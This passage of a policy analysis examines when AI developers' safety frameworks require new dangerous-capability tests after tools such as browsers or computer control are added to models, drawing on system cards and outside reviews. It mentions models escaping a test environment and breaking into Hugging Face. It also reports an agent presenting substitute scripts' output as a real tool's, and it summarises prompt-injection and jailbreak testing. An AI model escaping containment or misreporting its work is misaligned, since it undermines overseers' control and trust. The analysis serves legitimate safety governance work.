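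| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months, or the public release of a significantly more capable model | Probably none at launch, but the next report covers the model, perhaps using old test results |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | A material increase in capability, typically checked after further training | None unless the company chooses to run a check |

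Other developers, including Microsoft, also retest their models periodically. For added tools, the important detail is whether the policy requires the developer to repeat the tests with its current products attached or only to review existing results.

### Where scheduled reviews help

A scheduled review can catch improvements that do not come with a product launch. If outside programmers publish a much better hacking scaffold in July, attackers can do more with a model released in April, even though its developer has launched nothing new. A rule based only on the developer's own products would not trigger a new test, but a full test scheduled for October would catch the improvement if the testers used the new scaffold.

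Scheduled reviews can also catch several small additions that each look harmless. In the earlier example of three untested additions, the model went from completing fifteen hacking tasks in April to twenty-five in February, past the warning level of twenty-four. If the developer also ran a full test every six months, the October test would show it completing nineteen. The model would still pass the warning level in February, two months before the next test in April.

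Whether the October test prevents this depends on how the developer uses the result. The score has just risen by four tasks in six months. If the developer allows for another four by April, it expects a score of at most twenty-three and carries on, but if it allows for five, it expects twenty-four and has to strengthen its safeguards in October, before the later launches. The decision depends on a difference of one task, which a forty-task test is not nearly precise enough to settle. Testing every three months would help by shortening the period the forecast has to cover, but Anthropic gave up that interval because it led to rushed work.

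A longer cycle also gives outsiders time to examine the evidence. METR received a private version of the August Risk Report's section on automated research, along with extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15, the report's coverage date, was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A second opinion is valuable when a model is this close to a threshold, and outsiders could hardly review every product launch in such depth. But METR published its review on November 5, almost four months after the coverage date. A review that takes this long can correct the company's general approach to risk, but comes too late to affect the launch of a particular tool.

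### Where they fall short

Measured triggers need tests that can still register improvement. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a warning from the August report about the unreleased model. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities." A trigger that depends on such tests will not respond to a more capable model, let alone to a tool that makes an existing model somewhat better. Calendar reviews still happen on schedule, but reviewers face the same problem with the tests. Anthropic's current rule is based on whether a model is significantly more capable, which lets the company use other evidence but also leaves more to its judgement.

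Even a perfect measure of capability would miss changes in what an agent can access, such as people's email accounts. A Risk Report covers safeguards as well as capabilities, so it could discuss such a change, but it might not do so until months after the agent went on sale.

Developers could shorten the wait for reassessment without running a full assessment every few weeks. Anthropic's old policy and Google DeepMind's current one both include a short, largely automated check that determines whether a model needs full testing. A developer could run the same check with each new tool attached. The check would need harder tasks where models already score near the top, and separate tests for skills that could be bottlenecks, because an average score would hide them. A developer knows in advance when its own products will launch, though not when outsiders will release new scaffolds, so it could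 run the check before each launch instead of waiting for the next scheduled review.

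## Reassessment triggered by a change to the product

A new product can launch between scheduled reviews, so under some safety rules a launch can itself trigger reassessment. OpenAI's rule applies when a deployment, meaning a model or product that the company puts into use, might reach a dangerous level of capability that its existing safeguards do not cover. A new product built on an old model may therefore need new tests even if the weights have not changed and no review is due. But someone has to judge whether the product might be more dangerous before anyone has tested it.

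### OpenAI's testing scope

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if no existing Safeguards Report addresses its risks. OpenAI uses two internal reports to make decisions under the framework. A Capabilities Report contains the results of the dangerous-capability evaluations. A Safeguards Report lists the ways a particular deployment could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work, and how much risk remains.

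A plausible chance is a low standard, since the developer need not think the product will probably reach the threshold. But the condition about existing safeguards narrows the rule considerably. If a model is below the High level in cybersecurity, adding a browser that might raise it to High brings the product under the framework. If the model is already at High and has a Safeguards Report, the same gain may not bring the product under the framework unless it could raise the model to Critical or the report does not cover the new product's risks.

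The framework gives four examples of deployments that it covers:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally
- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only OpenAI's own staff use
- any significant change in how an existing model is deployed, if it means the Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report is no longer "reasonably applicable"
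- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with unexpectedly significant increases in capability.

The example about frontier models is the easiest to apply, because a company knows when it is releasing one. Adding a browser to an old model does not create a new frontier model in the usual sense, but OpenAI has used the term more loosely. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists two agent products, Operator and deep research, among the frontier releases for which the company had published safety findings. Operator controls a web browser, and deep research searches the web at length and writes reports.

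The example about agentic systems refers to a whole system, which seems to include its scaffold, but it is unclear whose frontier the system must advance. If the frontier is OpenAI's best existing system, adding a new tool to an older model will rarely qualify, even if the tool makes that model much more capable. Anthropic's rule on significantly more capable models has the same weakness.

The example about changed deployment conditions fits added tools best. It applies when the product has changed so much from what the earlier reports described that either report no longer applies. It can therefore cover an old model with modest capabilities, or a tool that gives an agent new access without making it more skilled. OpenAI mentions enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding "significant new features", but does not define "significant".

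If the Safeguards Report relied on the model having no browser, a developer has a weak case for adding one without reassessment, even if the browser is a much smaller change than releasing the weights and the product team considers it insignificant.

The example about incremental updates matters when a developer fine-tunes a model to use its new tools. A footnote says that a model OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or compresses from one below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. METR's experiment with GPT-4, in which OpenAI's fine-tuning improved performance more than new tools did, gives some reason to think that training for tool use can cause such a rise. The footnote also doesn't distinguish between a parent model just below High and one far below it, although a small gain is much more likely to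 bring the first up to High.

### How the rule applies to three tools

The table shows when OpenAI's rule could cover a product that adds each kind of tool to an existing model. The entries apply the framework's wording and are not OpenAI's own examples.

| Tool | Could it take the model to a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover? | Could it substantially advance the frontier? | Could it make an earlier report inapplicable? |
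|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Yes, if the model failed tests because it lacked information | Unlikely for simple search, more plausible for an agent that researches for hours | Yes, if testers worked offline or the safeguards relied on limited internet access |
| Code interpreter | Yes, if the model could not run code in the first test | Unlikely if the company's other agents already run code | Yes, if the interpreter can reach networks or data that the reports did not consider |
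| Computer control | Yes, if important tasks require programs that work only through windows and buttons | Possible, especially after fine-tuning | Yes, if the safeguards read only text or assumed that a person would carry out each action |

#### A browser

A browser can let a model act online as well as find information. OpenAI gives the example of a biological evaluation that tests how well a system can work directly with tools, such as by ordering precursor materials online. A browser that can fill in order forms changes what the Capabilities Report should cover if the original test covered only the model's written advice, but it may add little that testers have not seen if they already tested this kind of tool use.

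The kind of browser also matters. A browser logged in to a customer's accounts can buy things and send messages, which a search tool that returns text from a fixed set of pages cannot do. Calling both products "web access" would hide the difference that is most important for the Safeguards Report.

#### A code interpreter

Running code lets a model try an attack, read the error and correct it, which contributed to the large difference in results in Project Zero's 2024 experiment. One of the two ways a model can reach High in cybersecurity is by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant software flaws. A model that could never run its own code during testing could plausibly move towards that level when it gets an interpreter.

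Most current hacking tests already let the model run code. Adding an interpreter to a chat product may only give it what the tested version already had, in which case the Capabilities Report still applies. In the invented example, the April model had a terminal, so an interpreter would add almost nothing to its score. The developer would still have to check that the interpreter could not connect to outside systems or reach another customer's files.

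#### Computer control

Computer control is the hardest of these tools to assess because an agent that can use a mouse and keyboard can potentially use any program a person can, including programs that did not exist when the model was tested. It may also work for hours without anyone watching. The Preparedness Framework treats the ability to carry out a long harmful operation without human direction as a research area and sets no threshold for it. But if a model is at High or Critical in any of the main categories, OpenAI requires a Safeguards Report on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

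Such a report can argue, for example, that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. Evidence from a chat assistant would not be enough to support that claim for an agent that controls a computer, so the developer would have to test the claim again or replace it with another.

#### The October agent

In the invented example, the October agent has a browser and computer control. Its model completed twelve hacking tasks in April, and the warning level was twenty-four. To reach that level, the agent would have to complete twelve of the twenty-eight tasks the model failed. That would be a large gain, but the April test was offline, and the model could have failed many tasks for lack of information. A cautious developer would therefore consider it plausible that the agent could reach the warning level. A separate reason to test again is that the April Capabilities Report described a model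 that could not look anything up.

The broken conversation filter is a fairly weak reason for reassessment. OpenAI writes Safeguards Reports for systems that reach a threshold, and the April model was below one, so there might be no report for the new product to make inapplicable. If the model had been at High in April, the filter's inability to read screenshots would be the clearest reason to reopen the assessment.

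OpenAI can also reassess safeguards without reassessing the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the existing Astra model. The company carried over Astra's capability levels but prepared a new Safeguards Report for the agents. This makes sense when the model is already in the highest category, as Astra is in cybersecurity, because added tools can't raise its level further. In biology, however, OpenAI treats Astra as High, so a tool could still take it to a higher level.

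### Who decides unclear cases

When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides. The group is made up of leaders from across the company. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and appoints its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs.

The group then recommends whether to deploy, but the leadership makes the decision and can act without the group's participation. A board committee may review a decision, and the board may reverse it. Employees can report possible violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

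These checks depend on someone raising the case. The framework gives the advisory group the final word on ambiguous cases but does not specify who must refer them. A product team that considers its new browser an ordinary feature may not see the case as ambiguous, and so may not refer it. Without a referral, there would be no test results for an employee to request and no recommendation for the board to review.

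Outsiders would struggle to notice the omission. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and the reasons for its decision for "major deployments", another term it does not define. If a new tool launches without a system card, customers cannot tell whether the advisory group excluded the product or never heard about it. OpenAI could make this clear with little effort by publishing a one-paragraph explanation for each agent product the group excludes.

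### Judging a gain before measuring it

OpenAI's rule is partly circular. The company must test a product that could plausibly reach a new threshold, but testing is the best way to find out whether it could. If staff assume that a browser adds little, they do not test the product, so they have no test result that could show they were wrong.

Staff can find evidence that a gain is plausible before running a new test. They can look at how far the model was below the threshold, whether the first test included a similar tool, and why the model failed. They can also consult experiments on other models, but those results range from no clear gain to a twentyfold increase in score, so people who want to launch and people who want to test can both find support in them.

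If a developer wrongly expects a product change to bring a large gain in capability, it runs a test, sees the mistake and loses some time. A developer that wrongly expects no gain won't find out until an incident or a later test exposes the problem. When developers review their past decisions, they may therefore find many unnecessary tests and few missed ones, even if they have missed several. They could correct for this by testing a random sample of the products they had decided not to test.

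OpenAI's four examples depend on such predictions to different degrees. The company doesn't need a new test to know that it is releasing a frontier model. Staff can also check fairly easily whether a report still applies by comparing its list of tools and safeguards with the product. The example about "unexpectedly significant" increases is the most circular, because a company can hardly know in advance that an update will be unexpectedly capable. It can apply that example only to products it has already measured in some way.

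A rule can avoid the circularity by using a trigger that staff can observe directly, such as the presence of a tool. OpenAI has adopted such a rule for monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the company made after its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The company first paused research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access.

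OpenAI then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. After deciding on August 7 that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Earlier monitoring had focused on the work OpenAI considered riskiest and did not cover every run with tools. Under the new rule, nobody has to estimate how much a tool adds to a model's abilities before monitoring begins.

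OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. Repeating a full dangerous-capability assessment for each new tool would take expert time and may delay a launch by weeks. An observable trigger is therefore easier to justify if it leads first to a short test, and to a full assessment only if that test shows a gain.

### A screening test for new tools

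OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets new AI laws. The framework says OpenAI may run "lighter-touch model evaluations", separate from a full assessment, to decide whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated report. OpenAI could run these when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed.

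The Preparedness Framework already includes quick automated tests, called scalable evaluations. Each has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The company can follow these tests with slower work, such as laboratory studies and expert attacks. But the company requires the automated tests only after deciding that the framework covers a deployment. Running them earlier would give staff evidence for that decision.

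#### How a screen could work

The developer in the invented example could screen its October agent with ten tasks instead of forty. Staff would draw the ten at random from the twenty-eight tasks the April model failed and run them with the browser and computer control attached. They would agree beforehand to run the full test if the agent succeeded at two or more.

Suppose the agent can still do everything the April model did and always completes the tasks within its ability. The chance that the screen leads to a full test then depends on how many extra tasks the agent can do.

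| Extra tasks the agent can do | Score on the full test | Chance that the screen leads to a full test |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12 | 0% |
| 2 | 14 | 12% |
| 5 | 17 | 60% |
| 9 | 21 | 93% |
| 12 | 24 | 99% |

With a quarter of the runs, the screen would almost always detect an agent that had reached the warning level of twenty-four. It would rarely require a full test of an agent that solved only two more tasks. The screen is efficient because it draws from the tasks the model failed, and tasks the model could already do could not show a gain.

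Real agents perform inconsistently, so a model with no new tools might complete a task in October that it happened to fail in April. Staff should therefore also run the ten tasks without the new tools, under otherwise identical conditions and with refusals removed in both runs.

A random draw of tasks can easily miss a gain in one critical skill. If the browser helps with only three of the twenty-eight failed tasks, this screen has a 28% chance of leading to a full test. That may be acceptable if the three tasks are unrelated, but not if they all test the one step an attacker could not complete before. Staff should deliberately choose tasks that test such a step and treat even one success on them as a reason to test further.

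Even a good screen cannot prove that a product has become dangerous. OpenAI notes that some evaluations help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not establish that it has. A screen can therefore be much cruder than a full assessment, as long as it misses very few dangerous products. The full assessment can then identify the false alarms.

Hacking tasks do not test for new access or broken safeguards, so the developer would need a few other checks before launch. Staff could list the new actions the agent can take and compare them with those in the earlier report. They could also run a set of harmful screenshots through the existing filter to see whether it catches them. If the filter cannot read images at all, staff would learn within minutes that it needs work, without needing a capability score.

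#### The weak point in OpenAI's version

OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run lighter-touch evaluations, so it does not promise one for any particular launch. The two triggers it suggests could also miss added tools. One is an update to the model, and adding a browser without changing the weights may not count as an update. The other is a reason to believe that the model's risks have changed, which is partly circular because the evaluation is meant to help determine whether they have.

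A firmer rule would require the screen whenever a product gives a model a new kind of tool, new permissions or a much larger budget. The developer could keep a list of tools its full assessments already cover and skip the screen for those. For example, it would run the screen when it first adds a browser that can log in to accounts, but not when it adds a second search engine with the same access as the first.

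### Updating the report under the European code

When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks. But the newer framework covers less extreme harms, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A new tool could therefore require reassessment under the newer framework but not the older one.

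The newer document also covers harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to interfere in elections, a risk that the Preparedness Framework leaves to other policies. A tool that lets an agent post on social media might increase that risk a lot but have little effect on risks from weapons or hacking. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better against manipulation than testing a model beforehand. A new assessment for such a tool might focus on whether the company can detect a campaign rather than on how persuasively the model writes.

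For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. The code of practice behind this commitment uses nearly the same general test, but it explicitly lists access to additional tools as a possible reason for an update, while OpenAI's summary does not. The table compares the parts most relevant to added tools.

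| Subject | European code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model | Material changes in capabilities, tendencies or affordances, for example through further training, additional tools or more computing at the time of use | Material changes in capabilities through further training |
| Changes in use | Material changes in how the model is used or built into AI systems | Uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk |
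| Timing for a deliberate change | The developer finishes the assessment and updates the report before the change reaches the market | No deadline stated |
| Exemption from the six-month update | Capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not materially changed |

OpenAI presents its list as examples, so the company could still treat a new tool as a reason to update its report. Its line about integrations nearly covers this case, but it applies only when the integration materially increases risk, so someone has to assess the risk before deciding whether a full reassessment is needed. The code's line about affordances depends on what the model can use in its environment. Staff can check that without running an evaluation, though they still have to decide whether the change is material.

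The difference would matter for the October agent if its hacking score stayed at twelve. Its capabilities, narrowly defined, would be unchanged, but it could now use people's email accounts and browsers. Under the code, that is a change in affordances, probably a material one. The developer would have to complete its assessment before launch. Someone who read only OpenAI's summary might conclude that no update was needed.

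The code's commitments apply to the companies that sign it, and OpenAI describes its document as a public summary of how it follows them. The code's fuller list therefore still applies to OpenAI, but the shorter list in its document makes it harder for outsiders to predict what the company will do when it adds a tool. This is especially so because updated reports go to the EU's AI Office, and companies need not publish them in full.

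The code also suggests light tests between full assessments, for example when a model's affordances change. This fills the gap in OpenAI's version, because a new tool changes the model's affordances even if its weights stay the same. A developer could follow the code by screening each new kind of tool and updating the report only when the screen or the review of access finds a material change.

The six-month update is a weak safeguard when tools are added to older models. OpenAI applies it only to its most capable frontier models, and makes an exception if it plans to release a more capable one within a month. An older model can therefore miss the update while customers still use it through new products. A model is also exempt if it is similarly safe to, or safer than, another that the developer has already assessed. For an old model with new tools, that comparison is valid only if it accounts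 for the tools available to each model.

### American state laws and other developers

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. It leaves large developers to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Fine-tuning a model for computer control could plausibly qualify. Connecting an unchanged model to a browser is harder to classify, because the law does not specify whether tools are part of the model. New York's RAISE Act, which the state revised to resemble California's law, does not specify this either.

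The Frontier Governance Framework also serves as OpenAI's framework under the Californian law, but it sets no test for what counts as a substantial modification. Its detailed rules on updating a report apply to models subject to EU law. A browser could therefore require an updated report under EU law without clearly requiring one under the Californian law.

Amazon promised in its 2025 framework to re-evaluate deployed models before major updates that could meaningfully enhance their "underlying capabilities". That wording fits further training better than a new tool. Like OpenAI's rule, it is also circular, because Amazon must predict the enhancement before testing for it. Meta's 2025 framework covered tools mainly in the first test, where the company tried to account for the tools and scaffolds that attackers could already use. This approach reduces the need to trigger reassessment later,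 but it depends on how well Meta anticipated its own products.

### The planned rewrite of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI may soon change its rule. On August 18, 2026, it told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote the same day that the new approach would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. It gave no publication date or draft text.

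The rewrite does not seem to have been published yet. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new framework among its posts from October 7 to November 9. On November 17, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assessed models using the 2025 framework's categories and its High and Critical levels. The April 2025 rules on testing scope therefore appear to still apply.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It had not published a revision when Astra reached that level in cybersecurity in September 2026, although it did introduce stricter safeguards for the model. When OpenAI gives Astra a new hacking tool, the decision to reassess therefore depends almost entirely on whether the Safeguards Report still applies.

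OpenAI says the rewritten framework will better reflect "the environments in which [future models] operate". That could lead to a clearer rule for tools, since a browser or a logged-in account is part of a model's environment. The company has not said whether a change of environment will require new tests. Its monitoring rule for Astra is a precedent because it applies whenever the model has tools, regardless of what anyone expects those tools to add.

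## Products launched with new capability tests

Some developers have tested an agent product itself for dangerous capabilities instead of relying on the assessment of an earlier model. In each launch in the table, the developer had also trained the model further or built a new one, so the published scores measure what the product could do as a whole and rarely show how much its tools contributed.

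| Product | Launch | Card | What changed in the model | Change in risk classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | Training on browsing tasks | OpenAI's first Medium in cybersecurity |
| ChatGPT agent | July 17, 2025 | Same day | New model in the o3 family | OpenAI's first High in biology |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 1, 2025 | Same day | Training in multi-step reasoning | Reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
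| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | November 18, 2025 | Training on long coding tasks | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | Same day | New coding model | OpenAI's first High in cybersecurity |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Same day | New general model | From High to Critical in cybersecurity |

### Operator: a new model in an existing product

OpenAI released Operator, its browser-controlling agent, as a research preview in January 2025. Operator first ran on a model based on GPT-4o. On May 23, OpenAI switched it to a version of the newer o3 model with some additional fine-tuning, according to an addendum to the o3 and o4-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025). The company kept the same layered approach to safety.

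When OpenAI moved Operator from GPT-4o to o3, it changed the model and kept the browser, which is the reverse of adding a tool to an existing model. The company's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports prompt-injection test results for both versions. The GPT-4o version ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages in 82% of cases and the o3 version in 89%. When an attack tried to make the agent fetch private data and send it out, the GPT-4o version resisted in 58% of cases and the o3 version in 75%. These tests measure safeguards, not dangerous capabilities, but they show that a safeguard result for one model may not hold for another model in the same product.

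### Deep research: the same model with and without a browser

OpenAI launched deep research for subscribers to its most expensive plan about three weeks before it published the system card. In a statement quoted in *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary on the launch, OpenAI said it had already tested the underlying model and rated it Medium. It planned to publish the card when it extended access to the cheaper Plus plan. Fortune (2025) criticised the card as late. If OpenAI's account is right, it delayed the documentation but not the main tests. The first customers still used the product before outsiders could examine the results.

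According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), deep research ran on an early version of o3 trained to search, click, scroll and interpret files. The model could also run Python code in a closed environment without internet access. OpenAI tested it on more than 100 hacking exercises, with and without the browser. The table shows the results for the version OpenAI released.

| Level of exercise | No browser, 12 attempts | Browser, 12 attempts | Browser, 1 attempt | Browser, 1 attempt, without contaminated runs |
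|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| University | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

OpenAI concluded that contamination accounted for most of the large gain the browser appeared to provide with twelve attempts. In many runs, the agent had found crucial steps or complete answers in published solutions. When OpenAI removed those runs, the single-attempt results with and without the browser were within the margin of error of each other.

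The model met OpenAI's indicator for Medium even without the browser, so the new classification did not depend on the added tool. Without browsing, it scored nearly three times as high on the university exercises as o1, an earlier reasoning model, though the comparison is approximate because OpenAI tested o1 on a slightly older set.

This experiment comes close to isolating the browser's effect, since the model's weights were the same in both conditions. But OpenAI had checked that every exercise was solvable offline and had downloaded any software packages the model would need. The test could therefore show whether a browser made tasks easier when they were already solvable offline, but it left out tasks that are impossible without looking something up, where a browser should matter most.

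Browsing produced small gains in biology that contamination cannot explain. On unpublished questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the model scored 68% without the browser and 72% with it. OpenAI also found that browsing improved performance on 350 unpublished virology questions, because the model could look up useful information but not the answers themselves. Browsing made no difference on software repair or machine learning competitions.

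OpenAI left the browser off in one test where models had to reproduce changes to the company's own code, because the agent might have leaked that code onto the internet. When a tool makes a test unsafe to run in its usual form, the developer has to build a safer replica or accept a gap in the results.

### ChatGPT agent: High as a precaution

ChatGPT agent combined deep research's long web searches with Operator's control of a browser. It could also use a terminal with limited network access and connect to outside services such as Google Drive. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that this model could do so.

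OpenAI's reason was the combined effect of small gains. In February, the deep research card had already reported that several biology tests put OpenAI's models "on the cusp" of helping novices in this way. ChatGPT agent was a small improvement on models already near the threshold. OpenAI argued that recent gains might each look minor but could together carry a model across it. The earlier example of three untested additions has the same problem, because no single step looked large enough to act on.

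#### The evidence on biology

OpenAI's automated tests showed little sign of a jump in capability. With browsing on and refusals removed, the agent scored no higher than earlier models on the virology questions. It scored highest of the models OpenAI compared on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but below the median expert's 42%. Both the agent and o3 with a browser scored above 20% on questions about each of the five stages of creating a biological threat.

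SecureBio found a clearer difference. Eight of its staff tested a version of the agent without refusals, using hard questions, which o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten runs, and control questions, which o3 and other leading models always got right. On virology, the agent did no better than o3, answering the controls correctly and failing all fifteen hard questions. But on ten advanced biology questions that required a thorough literature search, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

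With only ten questions, an agent no better than o3, with a 15% chance of getting each one right, would still get at least four right about one time in twenty. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model in the comparison. The pattern is still informative because the gain appeared only where searching would help. SecureBio concluded that the agent's ability to find and combine sources gave it some qualitatively new capabilities that a malicious actor would find useful.

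The practical tasks gave mixed results. The agent wrote nearly perfect code for designing DNA fragments. It partly succeeded at a task about obtaining a pathogen, getting past an error that had often stopped earlier models. When it could not install a protein design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's. o3 had made the same kind of false report.

The product also seems to have changed while SecureBio was testing it. During two sets of questions, the agent stopped searching the web and running code, answered after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and scored lower than o3. Outside testers who use a product through its normal interface get whatever scaffold the developer is running that day, so a low score may reflect a temporary fault.

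OpenAI also gave seven biosafety and biosecurity experts three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. It performed at roughly expert level when answering questions and worse when it had to use tools, perhaps because of technical faults. The experts expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and others with laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills, and the agent's errors could delay even a semi-experienced person by months, but a persistent, well-resourced novice was a real concern.

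That evidence does not fit the High threshold neatly, because the threshold concerns novices and the experts saw the greatest benefit for people with some training. None of the tests established that the agent had reached that threshold. OpenAI's decision makes sense because, when a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, better evidence may arrive only after people have misused the product.

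#### Testing the safeguards

Once OpenAI had treated the product as High, its case for release depended on safeguards. It trained the model to refuse weapons requests and added two layers of monitoring for biological content. The monitors scanned users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. This coverage matters for an agent because dangerous information may first appear in a search result.

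The UK AI Security Institute tested these safeguards over four rounds, starting with o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards. It found seven universal attacks, meaning methods that work across many harmful requests. All seven also worked when tested on early versions of ChatGPT agent, which led OpenAI to fix the weaknesses before releasing the product.

OpenAI also recruited 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety to attack the product while it used browsing and other tools. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed these problems or decided on review that the policy allowed the content. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous material, but only about 65% of what it flagged was dangerous. A precautionary classification also burdens legitimate biologists.

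OpenAI designed a study to test whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, helped novices answer questions about making dangerous biological agents. People with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology took two one-hour quizzes, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. On questions about abrin, a plant toxin, average scores were 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On questions about anthrax, they were 36.9% and 37.8%. The study was designed to detect only a large effect, so the results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a modest one. The study also did not measure how much ChatGPT agent would help without its safeguards.

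Some other protections were weaker than in the earlier product. ChatGPT agent resisted attempts to make it fetch and reveal private data in 67% of cases, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator. It refused high-stakes financial tasks 89% of the time, compared with 98%. These figures leave out the product's other defences. OpenAI also turned off the agent's memory and restricted what its terminal could download. It said it might revisit both restrictions; lifting either would make the product different from the one tested.

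#### Hacking tests without the browser

In cybersecurity, OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent was about as capable as o3 and below the High capability threshold. The model worked in a version of Linux with common hacking tools installed, which a customer's terminal would not offer. But OpenAI relied on results without browsing, so that the model couldn't look up solutions. The finding therefore doesn't cover the model with a browser, which was central to the product and which a real attacker would have.

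OpenAI had replaced many of the exercises with harder ones, on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower, so it retested o3 and o4-mini on the new set to compare them with ChatGPT agent. Without the retest, ChatGPT agent might have looked much weaker than these older models.

In August, OpenAI also treated its next main model, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology. This suggests that general progress was bringing its models to this level anyway, and the agent may have reached it only slightly earlier.

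### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: more reasoning and more training

Google's Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers, which is closer to a scaffold that runs several attempts than to a tool such as a browser. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) also describes new reinforcement learning on multi-step problems and a collection of high-quality mathematical solutions, so Google changed the model and how it ran at the same time.

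Google ran a full set of dangerous-capability tests on its new Deep Think mode because of "exceptional differences" from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think's improvement over that model varied greatly between tests. It scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, up from 21.6%, and 87.6% on a programming benchmark, up from 74.2%. On tests of AI research work, it performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It solved only three of 13 hard hacking challenges, which Google did not consider a substantial improvement over earlier models. A developer that ran only the AI research tests might have concluded that the new mode added little.

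The main change was in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where Google concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold but could not yet determine whether it had reached the critical level. Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice benchmark Google reported in this area, but Google relied mainly on the model's general capabilities and a study in which 15 experts estimated that it gave attackers substantially more help than web searches with some stages of an attack. Like OpenAI two weeks earlier, Google added safeguards as a precaution.

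The version Google tested used a slightly different reasoning prompt and different settings for long answers than the version it released. Google judged that these differences did not meaningfully affect its assessment. That is reasonable for small adjustments, though developers make the same kind of judgement when they decide that a new scaffold needs no test. Versions also differed in larger ways. The Decoder reports that a slower version of Deep Think, which Google gave to selected mathematicians and researchers, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the public version reached bronze. Testing a fast version cannot establish an upper limit on what the same approach could do with hours of computing.

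### Codex: a scaffold feature that outside testers could switch on

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a model for OpenAI's coding agent. Its main new feature was compaction, which lets a model continue a task after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Compaction needs software around the model, but OpenAI also trained the model to use it. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) attributes much of the model's improvement in hacking to this ability to work for longer.

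OpenAI ran its tests with up to ten context windows. It has published results for both GPT-5.1 and the new model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on four of its older simulated network attacks. GPT-5.1 completed one and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed all four. One of the four simulates an attack on a small online retailer. In July, neither ChatGPT agent nor the other models OpenAI tested could complete it without being given part of the solution. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High, partly because its attacks were not consistent enough.

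Outside testers found much less improvement:

- Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, did not make full use of compaction. It rated the model similar to or slightly weaker than GPT-5. The new model solved nine of 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 and one.
- METR tried a scaffold with compaction and did not find that the model did significantly better than in its usual scaffold.
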